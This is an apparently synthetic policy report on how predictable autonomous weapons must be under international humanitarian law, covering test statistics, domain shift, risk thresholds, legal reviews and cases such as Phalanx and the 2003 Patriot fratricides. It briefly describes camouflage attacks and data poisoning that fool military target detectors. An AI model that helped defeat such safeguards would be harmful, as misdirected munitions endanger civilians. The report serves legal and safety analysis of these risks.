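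People can also understand how a weapon works without being able to explain a particular strike. The crew may know that their munition dives at the hottest engine, but if it keeps no record and destroys itself on impact, investigators may never learn which engine set it off. The campaign group Article 36 wants "explicability" to be a separate legal requirement, arguing that this would rule out certain kinds of system, give weapon reviewers something to look for, and make it easier to hold people to account for the systems that remain lawful.

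### Unpredictability without randomness

Most weapons do not behave at random, but they can still be unpredictable. A system is deterministic if the same input always produces the same result. A pressure mine is about as deterministic as a weapon can be, yet nobody can know in advance who its victims will be.

Suppose the outcome of using a weapon is *y = f(x)*, where *x* is everything the weapon's sensors detect and *f* is the rule by which it responds. If *f* is deterministic, the same *x* always gives the same *y*, but the user still has to know both *f* and enough about the surroundings to forecast *y*.

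The user of a landmine knows exactly how it responds to inputs (*f*) but knows almost nothing about the inputs it will receive (*x*). The reverse may be true of a neural network that has finished learning. The commander may have counted every vehicle in the valley, and the software may respond to each of them the same way every time, but nobody can work out that response beforehand. If the weapon keeps learning, *f* itself changes with the inputs it has received, although each change may follow fixed rules.

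A fence around a minefield makes the mines much more predictable because it limits who can step on them, even though their fuses stay the same. Operational predictability therefore depends on the user and the surroundings as well as the weapon, unlike determinism, which is a property of the weapon alone.

Randomness adds difficulties of its own. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warns that two newer types of AI, generative and agentic, can introduce "uncontrolled non-determinism". Generative AI produces content such as text and images, and agentic AI carries out tasks in several steps. Cummings considers both highly unsuitable for weapons because they also lack reliable reasoning, spatial awareness and the ability to check their own work. Such software may produce different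 results when run twice through the same scenario, so one successful test is weak evidence that it will succeed again, and investigators may be unable to reproduce a strike that went wrong.

Engineers can often make such software repeatable by fixing the starting value of its random number generator, so that it gives the same answer to the same question every time. This does not make the answer any easier to predict. A rule against random behaviour would therefore remove some of the difficulty of testing and investigation, but it would not address the unpredictability of landmines or opaque neural networks.

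### Predictable to whom?

The same weapon can be predictable to one person and unpredictable to another, because a forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. Spazian and colleagues describe the use of force as the work of a chain of people, including political leaders, developers, commanders, operators and advisers. The knowledge needed for a forecast is spread along that chain.

*Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, from the Future of Life Institute, describes a hypothetical case in which an autonomous weapon fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a house, apparently to kill a sniper. There is no sniper inside, and ten civilians die. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that snipers were unlikely to use that house, because glare from a nearby glass building spoils the view at the hours when patrols pass. The programmers had not designed the weapon to account for glare. Foreseeing the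 strike would have required both the soldiers' knowledge of the area and the programmers' knowledge of the software.

The law focuses mainly on the user, who decides on the attack. Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues at the University of Queensland conclude that users have a legal duty to be reasonably confident about how an autonomous weapon will operate before they deploy it.

That confidence does not have to rest on engineering knowledge. Marijan asks whether a commander has to understand how each node of an AI system connects to the others. Article 36 thinks the commander must know what falls within the target profile, including things that nobody intends to hit, but does not have to be a programmer. This seems right, as long as someone has translated the engineers' knowledge into statements a commander can act on, such as a warning that the munition also reacts to buses with their engines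 running.

Marijan observes that the use of commercial off-the-shelf technology, as in Ukraine, may bring in systems that have not been adequately tested for military purposes. A user who buys a component made for another market may have no developer to ask about target profiles. People can also misread a reliable model. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College, argues that armies should look beyond a model's reliability to its "cognitive fit" with the people who work with it.

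Civilians might also want to predict a weapon's behavior so they can avoid triggering it, and foreign governments might want assurance that it obeys the law. Marijan finds that armed forces are far more willing to inform their own operators than to let outsiders evaluate their systems, partly because openness could show an enemy how to poison the data or interfere with the weapon. If a treaty required predictability, governments would mostly have to trust one another's claims that their weapons met the requirement.

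### Predictable in what: the act, the target or the overall effect?

A user may want to predict the weapon's act (when and how it strikes), its target (what it strikes) or the effect of the attack (the total damage and harm). A forecast can be very accurate for one of these but little help with the others.

Suppose an area holds nineteen army trucks and one ambulance, and a munition's software cannot tell them apart. A commander who sends one munition does not know which vehicle it will hit, but the chance of hitting the ambulance is one in twenty. If the commander sends ten munitions and each hits a different vehicle, the military result is more certain, because the enemy will lose at least nine trucks, but the chance of hitting the ambulance rises to one in two. If all twenty vehicles were army trucks, the commander would still not know which one each munition would hit, but that would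 make no legal difference.

The main rules of IHL require different parts of this forecast. Distinction requires the user to know what kinds of thing the weapon will strike, but not, for example, which individual truck. Proportionality requires an estimate of the effects, which depend on who is near each possible target. A munition's route and dive angle matter to these rules only if they change what it hits or whom it harms.

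An attacker can also be confident about a weapon's overall effect while knowing nothing about the targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack in which ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said that AI had identified the targets, described the result in the chosen area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." This predicts the overall effect almost completely but doesn't identify any targets. It could support a lawful attack only if everything in the area was a lawful target. If a farmer had been in the field, the prediction would have been just as accurate, but it would have included an unlawful death.

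Failures raise a similar problem. In *Known Unknowns*, a later study of data problems in military systems, Holland Michel (2021) described failures that are inevitable but impossible to anticipate. Conditions in the field never quite match the data used in development, so some error will occur, but nobody can say when or in what form.

A government that fields thousands of such weapons can be almost certain that some of them will strike the wrong thing, but no individual commander can foresee which. The UNIDIR digest says that it may be impossible to hold anyone legally responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated, but that knowing all autonomous systems fail may itself be a reason to expect harm. This second argument applies most strongly to those who buy and field the weapons, because they can see the risk across all of them. A commander who launches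 one sees only a small risk, much like the risk that an ordinary bomb will malfunction.

### Surprising the enemy

Armies gain from surprise, so a legal requirement that weapons be predictable can seem to help the enemy. If a munition always behaves the same way, the enemy can learn the pattern and hide from the munition or lure it towards a decoy.

The predictability test requires a weapon's user, but not the enemy, to be able to foresee its effects. A commander can know a munition's target profile, search area and time limit while keeping all three secret, just as an encrypted message is readable only to someone with the key.

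Secrecy does not last, because the enemy can capture munitions and study past strikes. But a drone's software can pick the route, height and moment of attack at random, so even its own side cannot predict where it will appear next. Defenders then cannot time the attack, but the commander can still judge what the drone might hit if the target profile and search area stay fixed. As long as the random choices do not change who is nearby when the drone strikes, they do not reduce the commander's ability to foresee what the law requires.

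Surprising the enemy still conflicts with predictability when a weapon does something that nobody foresaw. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage* argues that AI-enabled systems are particularly valuable on land because they can "learn" to navigate uncertainty, which adversaries will struggle to overcome. If the learning affects only how a vehicle crosses broken ground, the commander loses little. If it also affects which objects the weapon attacks, the commander, like the enemy, may be unable to predict its attacks.

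In that case an army would have to give up some surprise, because the duty to direct attacks at military objectives applies even to weapons that would work better without it. The loss may be smaller than it looks. The same publication also says that commanders will not use systems they cannot trust, and a learning weapon that its own side cannot predict gives the enemy a chance to mislead it.

### Liivoja's case for and against the concept

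Rain Liivoja, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, examines predictability in a paper due to appear in the *Australian Army Journal*. The abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes how the term began as a technical description and became a proposed standard for governing weapons during the GGE's talks. The GGE repeatedly considered requiring autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable" but never agreed on it, and national policies on military AI largely avoid the term. States still had no common vocabulary six years after Holland Michel proposed one. Liivoja surveys several competing conceptions of predictability, including technical and operational predictability.

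Vagueness causes more problems when "predictable" is a standard than when it is a description. An engineer who calls a system fairly predictable has told colleagues something useful, and they can ask what the engineer meant. But if a treaty requires weapons to be predictable, a state can breach that duty, and the states may disagree about what they promised.

Liivoja finds two arguments for the concept of predictability: existing IHL supports it, and it lends itself to technical assessment. Both are sound, but they support different conceptions. Applying IHL depends on operational predictability, because the user has to judge a particular attack in a particular place. Technical assessment bears most directly on technical predictability, which engineers can examine before anyone has chosen a place. If an instrument required predictability without saying which sense it meant, a state could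 cite excellent test results as proof of compliance, even though the requirement's legal basis is the commander's foresight.

Liivoja, by contrast, raises four difficulties with requiring predictability. One is that being unpredictable to the adversary has military value. This is the weakest of the four if the text says that it is the user who must be able to predict the weapon. Another is that the concept is open-ended. A bare requirement of predictability does leave open who must be able to foresee what, but drafters can fix this by specifying both.

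The remaining two problems are harder to remove. Criteria are difficult to set in advance because a weapon's predictability depends on its surroundings, which negotiators cannot list. An instrument could respond by regulating what users must find out before an attack in any surroundings. Predictability is also hard to separate from reliability, explainability and traceability, which concerns whether people can reconstruct afterwards what a system did and why. A text that lists all of these without defining them leaves it unclear, as the ICRC's 2021 wording does, how to treat a weapon that meets one requirement and fails another.

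Liivoja concludes that any future instrument should state what predictability requires rather than leave the word undefined. This holds whether or not one favours the concept, because most of the difficulties come from the label. Drafters could write, for instance, that before activating a weapon the user must know which kinds of object in the area could trigger it, how long it will remain active and what harm to civilians to expect. The ICRC's 2024 treaty language already goes some way towards this. Such a clause would bind states with or without the word "predictable", though it would still have to say how confident the user must be.

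## How predictable is predictable enough, and can testing show it?

A clause specifying what users must foresee would also have to specify how certain they must be. Engineers usually express this as an error rate, such as a munition attacking the wrong type of vehicle no more than once in a thousand encounters. An error rate is useful only if trials can establish it and it still holds in combat.

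### What a clean test record shows

Suppose engineers drive *n* civilian vehicles past a munition one at a time, and the munition attacks none of them. Let *p* be the probability that it wrongly attacks any one vehicle. If the trials are independent, the probability that it attacks none of the *n* vehicles is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

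With 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 support one below about 0.1%. A single wrong attack among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. The true rate may be far lower, but the engineers cannot claim that without more trials, and lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many.

Independent trials are also hard to collect. Three thousand video frames from one flight over one bus amount to little more than one trial, because the frames are nearly identical. The engineers must also test for the right mistake, since three hundred runs without error against tanks do not show how the munition treats buses.

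Published tests do not always separate the two. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available detection software on military images taken from the air and from the ground. The study merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single class, "vehicle", so that it could evaluate software trained on civilian pictures. This shows whether the software can find vehicles, but a detector could get a perfect score while mistaking every bus for a tank, so nobody could use the scores to estimate *p*.

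### Why results from the test range may not hold in battle

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the battlefield resembles the trials, with similar vehicles, light and ground. Software that recognises objects in images is sensitive to all of these. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), some of whom belong to the US Army's research laboratory, worked on detectors that find vehicles in aerial images. They attribute the loss of performance in a new area to differences in road networks, city layouts, vehicle types, lighting, and the resolution and angle of the camera. Adapting a detector to the new area raised its score by 4–23% over training on the original area alone, a rough indication of how much performance an army could lose by not adapting it.

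A change of environment can also change which system performs best. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared detectors that look for landmines in images from drones and ground robots. The detectors ranked differently in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and larger models did not consistently hold up better than smaller ones. An army that chose the winner of a single trial might therefore buy the wrong system for the place where it later fights.

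Engineers can also weaken their own evidence. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a weapon trained on images from many climates but validated only in temperate Europe. If engineers keep adjusting the system until it does well in the European trials, those trials become part of its training and no longer measure its performance independently. The system can then fit the trials too closely and do worse in the tropics, even though its training images covered the tropics.

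The most careful recent test was of camouflage. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of them from the Dutch defence research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They then tested it on 303 photographs of seven of those types under branches, nets or multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The detector performed substantially worse. The vehicles were mostly close and easy to see, so the difficulty was in telling one type from another.

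The team next used image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs and retrained the detector. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms, rose by 20.1 points for branches and 14.4 for nets. The best gain for multi-spectral covers was 4.4 points, and it came only after the researchers tuned the image editor on 14 pairs of example pictures. Retraining can therefore repair a known weakness, but it worked least well for camouflage that was rare in the image editors' training data.

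The 93 photographs of vehicles under branches average about 13 for each type of vehicle. By the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect score on 13 photographs would be compatible with an error rate of about 20%. Stein and colleagues were studying how to improve detectors, which needs far fewer pictures than approving a weapon. But a state with no more data than this could promise very little about how a weapon would perform on a particular vehicle under a particular cover.

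An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. The 3/*n* rule relies on each encounter being a random draw, but a defender who learns what defeats a munition can present it with the same difficulty every time. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), deceptive changes to vehicles' appearance cut one detector's score from 99.5% to 38.2% on a small set of edited images. The legal danger arises when a decoy or false signal draws the munition towards people the commander never meant to put at risk, whereas a munition that overlooks a disguised tank only wastes a shot. The ICRC cites such interference as one reason why autonomous weapons are "inherently less reliable" in war than in peacetime.

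Weapons also interact with other systems, including the enemy's. An army that fields ten kinds of networked system has 45 pairs that could interfere with each other. Running 300 clean trials for every pair would take 13,500 trials, without testing any three systems together. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to identify the assumptions behind them. They focused on AI agents that gather information, use software tools and pass tasks to one another for a headquarters. In such a chain, each output becomes the next input, so the error rate of one step is a poor guide to the whole. Two components can each give a valid answer and still conflict when connected.

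Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions behind established testing, including that a system will repeat its behaviour and that old evidence remains current. They concluded that the agents weaken all eight. They studied software for headquarters and excluded simpler machine learning, so their conclusion does not automatically apply to a munition with one fixed image-recognition program. It applies more closely to a swarm, or to a weapon that stores information about what it encounters and uses it later.

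Even a simple weapon changes when its makers update the software. Strictly speaking, 3,000 failure-free trials of one version do not count as trials of the next. Developers can easily rerun recorded images through a new version, which will catch many faults but not those that appear only in conditions nobody recorded. A team that reruns the same images after every update also gradually fits the software to them. When both sides in a war revise their software every few weeks, there is little time for thousands of new trials. Richard and colleagues propose giving test evidence an expiry condition and a named owner who must renew it, so someone would have to keep deciding whether to approve the weapon for as long as it is in service.

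### Twenty civilian vehicles

Commanders will therefore often have to act without knowing the weapon's error rate where they are fighting. How much this matters depends on how many chances the weapon has to make a mistake.

Suppose a munition searching a valley for tanks passes 20 civilian vehicles. If it has an independent probability *p* of wrongly attacking each one, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. That is about 18% when *p* = 1% and about 88% when *p* = 10%. If it passes only five vehicles, the figures are about 5% and 41%.

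| Civilian vehicles passed | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |

Now suppose the commander has 300 error-free trials from a test range, but the valley looks different from the range, so *p* could be 1% or 10%. With 20 civilian vehicles present, the munition would probably hit none of them if *p* is 1%, but would probably hit at least one if *p* is 10%. With five, the gap between the two probabilities of hitting at least one narrows from about 70 percentage points to 36, and the higher probability falls by more than half. With none, the munition's error rate for civilian vehicles doesn't matter.

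The ICRC's proposed limits reduce this number of encounters without requiring anyone to learn more about the software. If five civilian vehicles an hour drive through the valley, cutting the search from four hours to one reduces the expected number from 20 to five. Halving the length of road the munition searches would halve it again, if traffic is even. The ICRC's strictest limit, allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, brings the number to zero.

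A cap on engagements instead limits the harm once the software has gone wrong. A drone that carries many small bombs and errs 10% of the time would wrongly attack two of the 20 vehicles on average, and three or more about one time in three. A munition that can strike only once would wrongly hit one at most, but the chance that something goes wrong is still 88%.

The cap matters more when errors come in clusters, as they often will. The calculation treats the 20 vehicles as independent, but if 12 of them are the same model of farm truck and the software mistakes that model for an armoured car, it may make the same error 12 times. Clustering raises the chance of a mission with no wrong attacks and also of one with many. If engineers report only an average error rate, the commander cannot see this difference.

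The same arithmetic shows how many trials the engineers would need if they did not limit the mission. To be 95% confident that the chance of a wrong attack stays below 5%, they need about 60 error-free trials for every civilian vehicle the munition will pass. That is about 300 trials for five vehicles, 1,200 for 20 and 6,000 for 100, all under conditions like those in the valley. The engineers usually lack such conditions for testing, so shortening the mission is the more dependable remedy. However, a munition that searches for one hour finds fewer tanks than one that searches for four.

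### Who could set the threshold?

The 5% in that calculation is arbitrary. IHL gives no figure for how much risk of a mistaken attack a commander may accept, and neither does the ICRC's word "sufficiently".

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a way to decide how much unpredictability is acceptable. They start from the ICRC's wording and object that predictability is a matter of degree, so nobody can sort weapons into predictable and unpredictable without first choosing a cut-off. They add that unpredictability should not count by itself, since a very unpredictable component that can do almost no harm might be acceptable. Their method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. An assessor considers the hazard, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they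 are, and which measures could reduce the harm. The assessor then places the weapon on a grid with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood, each 20 percentage points wide. Each square is rated negligible, low, high or extreme.

In the valley example, the risk rating depends on whether the assessor counts errors per vehicle or per mission. If destroying a bus and killing its passengers is "major" harm, the top level, then error rates of 1% and 10% per vehicle both fall in the lowest band and are rated "low". Over a mission with 20 vehicles, the 1% rate gives an 18% chance of at least one error, which is still rated "low", but the 10% rate gives an 88% chance, which is rated "extreme". With five vehicles, the 10% munition is rated "high". The ICRC's reading of IHL, under which the user must judge every strike that could follow from one activation, favours counting per mission.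 Even then, the grid rates an 18% chance of destroying a bus as a low risk, and a commander who accepted that risk would have trouble defending the decision. Blanchard and colleagues present the grid as a starting point and acknowledge that such grids have critics.

Their adjustment for the quality of the evidence is more useful than the grid. An unlikely event that the assessor knows little about can count as heavily as a likelier one backed by strong evidence. An 18% estimate drawn from a few trials in the wrong terrain would move up a band, which would change its rating from "low" to "high". The 3/*n* rule has a similar effect if the assessor uses the upper limit on the error rate instead of the best guess. Either way, a state that tests less has to treat its weapon as riskier.

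Blanchard and colleagues would leave the final cut-off to a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. Its members would weigh how badly a weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction against how much the military interest matters in that case. Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula for this from legal theory but put no numbers into it, because they think any numbers would look arbitrary while states agree on so little. They also concede it is hard to say who belongs to the global community whose tolerance for risk should count.

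The weighing itself is open to a legal objection. The proportionality rule allows an attacker to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but the rule against attacking civilians does not, and no military interest makes a deliberate attack on a bus lawful. Supporters of the method can answer that the forum would be judging the risk of mistakes. Armies already accept some of that risk whenever they fire, without saying how much. This answer works for honest mistakes made with a tested weapon, but it is much weaker if nobody has tested the weapon in the relevant conditions. The ICRC would call using such a weapon blind firing.

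*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a weapon is reliable only for a given task and a given user. If so, a single cut-off for each weapon would be the wrong kind of rule. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory jams more often in a swamp and most often in a sandy desert, but a trained marine who keeps clearing sand from the breech may get better results in the desert than a novice gets indoors. When a missile that homes in on radio waves predictably hits a civilian transmitter, the essay blames the crew rather than the weapon.

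This means no treaty could list acceptable error rates weapon by weapon, but a threshold for each mission is still possible. A state could set the highest acceptable chance of a wrongful attack per activation and leave its commanders to stay below it with whatever combination of training, terrain, duration and area they have.

In an essay for the Lieber Institute, William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, suggests that states will treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set in national policy how much of it each type of use requires. On a scale of zero to ten, a system that advises on using nuclear weapons might need a ten, and most systems involved in using force would need a high score. Boothby is realistic about who would decide, but his approach leaves each government to judge its own weapons by its own standard. It also requires a way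 of measuring trustworthiness, which researchers are still working on.

Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, use a comparison instead of a numerical threshold. They ask whether an autonomous weapon would be "at least as reliable with respect to legal compliance" as a non-autonomous one with the same intended effect. This is practical because both weapons face the same valley, so nobody has to decide whether 1% is a good score in the abstract, and because commanders already have to make such comparisons under their duty to choose the means that minimises civilian harm. But the comparison requires a measured error rate for the piloted drone too, and it can mislead if the alternative is itself a poor weapon. It is best treated as a minimum, because an autonomous weapon could pass it and still fall short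 of what IHL requires.

### What legal reviewers do with test results

In practice, the lawyers who carry out reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I are the first to apply a threshold. The article requires a review but sets no method, so Blanchard and colleagues doubt that it could enforce a risk threshold as it stands. Under a 2021 draft by the GGE's chair, which the ICRC quotes, reviewers should have "sufficient confidence" about a weapon's effects in its normal or expected uses, but they would still have to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

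A reviewer has to consider only the circumstances in which the armed forces intend to use the weapon. Boothby infers that the tests must reproduce those circumstances, including the kind, source and quantity of data that the software will receive and the tasks that soldiers will give it. The testers should also find out whether the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed. Boothby thinks they also need a complete list of what could make it go wrong, including enemy hacking, bias and misread instructions.

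No one can provide a complete list, because, as Holland Michel points out, some failures are inevitable but impossible to anticipate. Reviewers can respond by approving a narrower range of uses. Richard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI agents: the evidence can support narrow claims, such as those about a bounded mission with limits that the software enforces while it runs, but not broad claims about how a whole system will behave. For the munition in the valley, a reviewer could approve searches of up to one hour, on roads that carry no more than five civilian vehicles an hour, in terrain like that of the trials.

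Such conditions matter because, as Boothby notes, commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues to them are lawful, within the limits set by the review and the instructions for use. If the lawyers write only "approved" and leave out the conditions, the commander has no warning that the evidence came from somewhere else and cannot check the conditions against the valley.

UNIDIR designed its *Scenario Compendium*, the field manual it had announced earlier (UNIDIR, 2026), partly to help with these reviews. The compendium contains 43 scenarios, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026). Most are set in a fictional war between two states, Alpha and Beta, and the rest in a conflict between Alpha and an armed group.

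One scenario concerns the security of a road that civilians still use, and it raises legal questions similar to those of the 20 vehicles. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what the weapon would treat as an "immediate threat", whether its training data reflect local realities, and how it would detect that its own performance had degraded. In another scenario, a group of people moves along a forest trail at nightfall with long objects that sensors cannot identify. For each scenario, UNIDIR supplies favourable, adverse and uncertain versions of conditions such as civilian presence or communications. In the favourable version of the forest, gaps in the trees allow identification. In the adverse version, dense cover severely degrades the sensors, and in the uncertain one, the cover varies along the trail.

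A reviewer can use these versions to check where an existing weapon's test results still apply. Engineers can also start from the mission and work out how accurate a sensor would have to be for lawful use there. The uncertain version is the most revealing, because separate test figures for open and dense forest don't clearly show what to expect on a trail that runs through both.

The compendium contains no legal conclusions and leaves out the details of particular weapons, which each state is supposed to add. Two governments could work through the same forest scenario and reach different decisions, but they would at least be judging the same situation. UNODA's programme for the GGE's last session listed four workshops on the scenarios, one each morning from 31 August to 3 September, so delegates could practise on them the same week they settled their text.

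### Can explanations settle what tests cannot?

Passing a test does not show why a weapon passed. Boothby raises the possibility that software reaches the right answers for the wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning later produces a disastrous answer. Stein and colleagues describe how, in practice, detectors learn visual shortcuts that work in their training images but fail elsewhere. If every tank in the training photographs stood in mud, the software may have learned to look for mud. It could then correctly ignore 300 clean cars on a paved test range but attack a tractor in a muddy field.

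This is the best argument for explainable AI, meaning methods that show which features of an input led to an output. An engineer who saw that the software was responding to mud would know to send tractors through wet fields, and might find the fault in ten trials where random testing would have needed thousands. Explanations also help after a failure. Boothby points out that people can usually identify, understand and learn from a human decision-maker's mistake, but may be unable to tell in time what went wrong in an opaque system. The ICRC goes further and would reject at review any weapon that nobody can explain.

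Sceptics answer that armies already rely on things they cannot explain, such as mine-detection dogs. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* adds the examples of combat assault dogs and human soldiers. The comparison with autonomous weapons is imperfect, though. A handler usually stays close to the dog and can call it back. One dog's bad habit affects only that dog, while an army copies the same software, flaws included, into every munition it launches. People also have a fair idea of what confuses a dog or a frightened soldier, whereas AI can fail on changes that a human would consider irrelevant.

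A harder problem is that many explanations only approximate what the software does, as Marijan noted, so an army would have to find out how often they are right. That means more trials, and the 3/*n* rule applies to an explanation method as much as to a weapon. A method that highlights the gun barrel on 300 tanks may still not show what the software does with a lorry carrying drainpipes. A reviewer might also accept fewer tests than the weapon needs because an explanation sounds plausible.

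Making explanation a strict legal condition also raises a political difficulty. Boothby observes that weapons which search for and select targets are already appearing, and expects states fighting for survival to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage, whatever some lawyers conclude. Boothby thinks black-box systems should become more transparent over time, and that whether a system is transparent enough will be a judgement about the particular system and use.

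Explanations are therefore most useful to engineers looking for the next test, reviewers deciding what to approve, and investigators after a strike, because these people have time to use them. They are much less useful to a commander who has ten minutes to decide and needs to know what the munition might hit in this valley and how often it errs there. If neither the tests nor the explanations can provide that information, the commander can still find out how many civilian vehicles use the road and, if there are too many, wait, close the road or choose another weapon.

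## Would weapons already in use pass the test?

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that select their own targets, so there are real cases on which to try the ICRC's wording. The ICRC's 2021 position does not classify specific weapons as permitted or forbidden, so the verdicts below are this report's own application of that wording, and neither the ICRC nor any court has endorsed them. They depend mainly on whether the user, when activating the weapon, could reasonably anticipate what would trigger a strike and be satisfied that every such strike would be lawful.

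### Landmines

An unfenced anti-personnel mine fails the test because its user, despite knowing exactly how it works, cannot foresee who will step on it or in which year. In Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, the researcher Zachary Kallenborn calls landmines "simple autonomous weapons".

Fences, warning signs and sentries can limit whom a mine harms, but they rarely last as long as the mine does. Armies lose their minefield maps, and villagers return to farm the land.

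An anti-vehicle mine is a closer case. A person's weight will not normally set it off, but a loaded bus or a tractor may. If the mine is in a fenced strip guarded by soldiers and its fuse disables itself after a few weeks, the user can predict what might drive over it, and it could pass. Without the guards and the time limit, it fails for the same reason as the anti-personnel mine.

Most states have already banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, so whether these mines pass the test matters mostly for the states that have not. The ICRC treats that treaty as a precedent for excluding other weapons set off by their victims.

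### Guns that defend ships

Phalanx is a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, which many navies use as a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at fast objects approaching the ship. The captain who switches it on does not know which missile it will shoot at, but knows what kind of radar track will trigger it and that this can happen only within a few kilometres of the ship.

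An incoming missile also raises unusually few legal problems as a target. It is a military objective by nature, it carries nobody, and its legal status cannot change before the gun fires. The ICRC lists the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, among the places where users can most easily manage the risk to civilians.

Phalanx has still hit unintended targets. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the gun on the US frigate *Jarrett* fired at chaff, the metallic strips that ships release to confuse radar, and several rounds struck the battleship *Missouri*, which had released the chaff. In 1996 the gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

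In both accidents the crews could have known that a friendly ship or aircraft was close to the line of fire, so the accidents were failures to check the surroundings more than failures to understand the gun. Phalanx passes the test on the open sea when the nearby air and water are clear. It might fail in a harbour with helicopters overhead and houses behind the incoming missile, because its user would have to predict much more, including where the rounds that miss would land.

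### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar detects and display the results to operators as icons on a screen. It also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft, a procedure known as identification friend or foe.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Three incidents followed:

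- On 23 March a battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* named the dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Barry Main and David Rhys Williams.
- A Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News. None of the three deaths occurred in this incident.
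- In April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White.

In the first official explanation, US Central Command blamed a faulty identification transponder on the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the battery had 60 seconds to decide.

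The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, blamed a wider range of problems. Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Board found that the identification system "performed very poorly" and that batteries were poorly connected to other radars and could be "very much alone". It also found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators were trained to trust the software. It warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

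A largely automatic protocol suits a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to consider each track, but Iraq fired few missiles. The batteries engaged nine, and the Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two losses amount to roughly one per 20,000, an error rate that would look excellent on a test range. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would have needed some 60,000 error-free trials to show in advance that the rate was no higher. Yet the batteries fired at two friendly aircraft while engaging only nine enemy missiles.

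The designers could not have learned this from the software alone, because it depends on the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles in a particular war. The commanders knew that ratio. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that any aircraft over Iraq was almost by definition American or British. He asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, and argued that a system that can't tell a plane from a missile needs much more restrictive rules.

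Patriot, as the coalition used it in 2003, fails the test. Its users could not tell which friendly aircraft it would mistake for missiles, and they had not limited its use to make up for that. The identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, so the people who ran them could foresee the problem, but nobody had turned that knowledge into a rule that protected the pilots. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the system.

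The ban on indiscriminate attacks protects civilians, not an attacker's own pilots. None of the dead were civilians, so the deaths do not show that anyone broke that rule. They are still relevant to the ICRC's concern, because a battery that misidentifies a bomber as a missile might do the same with an airliner.

It is also unclear how autonomous these strikes were. Central Command described a decision by the crew, while SpaceNews reported that the Board found Patriot had been given too much autonomy. The Board's full report is classified. If operators approved each launch, Patriot falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, though operators who trust the software and have a minute to act may contribute little to the decision.

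### Harpy, the radar hunter

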